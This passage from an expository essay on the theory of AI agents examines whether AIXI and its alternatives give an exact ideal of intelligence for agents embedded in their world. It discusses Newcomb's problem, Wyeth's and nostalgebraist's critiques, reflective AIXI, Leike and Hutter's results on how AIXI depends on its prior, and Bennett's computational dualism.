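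|---|---|---|
| The best action | The agent's actions | Arguably AIXI |
| The best policy | Also whatever others learn about the policy | None |
| The best agent to build | Also the agent's program, hardware and speed | None |

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, has one answer when we evaluate individual actions and another when we evaluate policies. A player may take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds \$1,000. A reliable predictor has put \$1 million in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the open one. Because the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes brings \$1,000 more than taking only the closed one, but a policy of taking only the closed box earns the million.

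Someone who designs a player also has to know how the predictor works. If the predictor simulates the player, the player can't tell whether it is real or simulated, so Wyeth would take only the closed box. If the predictor reads neurons, the designer must find out which patterns of neurons it rewards, which can't be learned from any general theory of choice.

The best thing to build might not be intelligent. Wyeth's example is a boat in a world about to flood. Because the best choice depends on details of the universe, Wyeth thinks a solution as general as AIXI is unlikely.

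*What makes a theory of intelligence useful* adds the test of whether arbitrary choices in a theory's definitions change its results. The number of different symbols a Turing machine can write doesn't change what it can compute. The choice of universal machine makes little difference to Solomonoff induction, but it can matter to AIXI. Wyeth expects the best embedded agent to depend far more on such choices. The best pattern of cells in the Game of Life would probably look nothing like the best string on a Turing machine's tape, and the best program for one computer may not run on another. Wyeth doubts that some problems of embedded agency have precise solutions, but admits a possible bias, having worried that the situation would otherwise be unwinnable.

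Orseau and Ring's space-time model is a partial counterexample to the claim that embedded agents have no exact ideal theory. It gives an exact standard for judging these agents but no method for meeting it, and the string that encodes the best agent changes with the world. AIXI's formula can provide both a standard and a method for choosing actions because it ignores everything about the agent except its actions.

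### A theory that might describe nothing

Perhaps an ideal theory could ignore limits on computing power but keep the other features of embedded agents. Wyeth has pursued this idea but worries that it could produce a "theory of nothing". If the universe can perform only a limited amount of computation, an embedded agent with unlimited computing power can't exist in it.

A theorist could instead study what happens as computing power grows. But the result may depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than that of the world around it. Suppose that an agent plays matching pennies, that it wins if the two choices match, and that neither player can make random choices. Each knows the other's program:

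- If the agent's computing power grows faster, it can eventually simulate its opponent before every round, and it always wins.
- If the opponent's power grows faster, the agent always loses.
- If they grow at the same rate, neither may be able to finish simulating the other, and the result depends on further details.

In all three cases both players' computing power grows without limit, so "the ideal agent with unlimited computing power" doesn't determine a single result. AIXI resembles the first case, because it is more powerful than any environment in its class. Reflective AIXI resembles the third, although its oracle also lets the players randomize.

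An exact theory may be possible for some problems of embeddedness even if there is none for the best use of limited resources. Wyeth points out that the corruption of an agent's code has more to do with side channels than with limited computing power. For example, a cleaning robot should learn that radiation changes its actions, however fast its processor is.

### Ranking strategies from outside

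The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* that taking embeddedness seriously makes ideals such as AIXI useless. These ideals treat rationality as a search, in which the agent compares all the strategies in some set and follows the best. But the search usually takes more computing power than the strategies do.

For example, a robot might have one second for each move and a million possible programs that each need a second to run. Testing them one after another would take more than eleven days, so the robot can't carry out the search. If its designers give it twelve days per move, the robot can finish the search, but it could also run programs that think for twelve days. The search hasn't tested any of those, so nobody has shown that it is the best strategy with the longer time limit.

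A commenter objected that this is a problem of limited resources, not embeddedness, since an agent like AIXI could be part of an uncomputable world. nostalgebraist replied that the problem would recur in that world, because a world that could run AIXI would also allow other uncomputable strategies, which AIXI doesn't search. The problem would stop recurring only if a search were itself one of the strategies it searched, which nostalgebraist thought conceivable but not very relevant to our world.

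The commenter then gave reflective AIXI as an example. Its class contains its own optimal policy, so it doesn't need to be more powerful than the strategies it considers. nostalgebraist had seen the papers but thought they were only about game theory, and now agreed that they were very relevant. But nostalgebraist's agreement was limited, because reflective AIXI explains why reflective AIXI is well designed, but not why a real robot is or isn't.

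The counterexample shows that an agent inside its world can be optimal among strategies as powerful as its own, so an exact theory is possible for that comparison. It doesn't help the robot with one second per move, which has no reflective oracle. A theory that ranks weak agents by how well they use their resources remains much harder.

### Is AIXI itself an exact ideal?

The critics who demand an exact theory of embedded agents assume that AIXI provides one for agents outside their world. Leike and Hutter showed that it does so only relative to the choice of universal machine, which determines its prior. Besides the priors that make AIXI follow almost any policy, they constructed one that makes it indifferent between all its possible actions during a limited lifetime.

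The construction adds one bit to the start of every program for each step of the agent's life. If the bit is 0, the environment receives the agent's action unchanged. If it is 1, the environment receives the opposite action. In the one-step example from the beginning, where environments A and B had weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the extra bit splits each environment into two equally likely versions:

| | Weight | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 0 |
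|---|---|---|---|
| A, action unchanged | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| A, action reversed | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| B, action unchanged | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| B, action reversed | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected reward | | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both actions are now optimal. The same happens over a longer life, because each step has its own extra bit and the agent learns nothing about later bits from earlier ones. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this machine is unnatural. Its shortest program is longer than the agent's life, and the result fails if the agent lives longer while the machine stays the same.

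They also showed that the usual standards of optimality guarantee little. If one machine defines AIXI and another defines the Legg-Hutter measure, AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, while any computable policy can score close to the highest under a suitable machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy meets this standard in the class of all computable environments, because wherever it first differs from another policy, some environment rewards its choice forever and punishes the other. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard but is a "relative theory".

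### Does the problem come from dualism or from the prior?

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, traces this relativity to the separation of software from hardware. In Bennett's model, the mind is a program $f_1$, its interpreter is $f_2$ and the surrounding reality is $f_3$, so success depends on $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, not on $f_1$ alone. If AIXI is defined using one machine and intelligence is measured using another, Bennett compares AIXI to an agent that acts in one reality while a different reality determines its success.

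This confuses two possible meanings of "interpreter". In the proofs, the universal machine determines how much weight each hypothesis gets. It doesn't have to be the computer that runs the agent. Engineers could move an approximation of AIXI to different hardware without changing its prior, or change its prior on the same hardware. Only changing the prior would produce the failures that Leike and Hutter describe.

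Agents with less dualism can also be misled by a bad prior. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues predict their own actions, but an unlucky choice of universal machine can still make them ignore plans that would succeed. A dualist agent can overcome a bad prior by exploring more, as Thompson sampling does in computable games, so fixing the problem doesn't require removing the dualism.

Leike and Hutter blame a lack of exploration. Unlike a predictor, which sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. They suggest adding an exploration component or making the agent optimistic. Wyeth suspects that giving AIXI a long record of interactions to learn from would also help. That would be safer than extra exploration where mistakes are fatal.

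Bennett's alternative uses a finite vocabulary of facts to describe the part of the world where the thinking takes place. A policy is a set of these facts that limits what the agent may do. The agent should prefer the "weakest" policy that fits its examples, meaning the one compatible with the most completions. In Bennett's experiments, weak policies generalized at 110% to 500% of the rate of simple ones. In later work, Bennett (2024) emphasizes that living things delegate control to cells and organs that adapt at their own scales, an idea close to Ngo's coalitions.

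Bennett proves that no way of choosing policies learns from fewer examples than choosing the weakest, but the proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is a prior over tasks. The ranking of policies by weakness also depends on the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary contains only two facts, "the lamp is on" and "the door is closed", and each is a policy that fits the examples. Each policy has two completions, one with the other fact and one without it. If the vocabulary gains the fact "the door is open and squeaking", the lamp policy has three completions and the door policy still has two, so the lamp policy is weaker. Adding "the lamp is off and warm" instead would make the door policy weaker. Bennett states the first optimality result relative to a vocabulary and a task, then looks for a limit that no particular vocabulary constrains. With the mind inside the environment, someone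 still has to choose a vocabulary and a distribution over tasks, much as AIXI's designers have to choose a universal machine.
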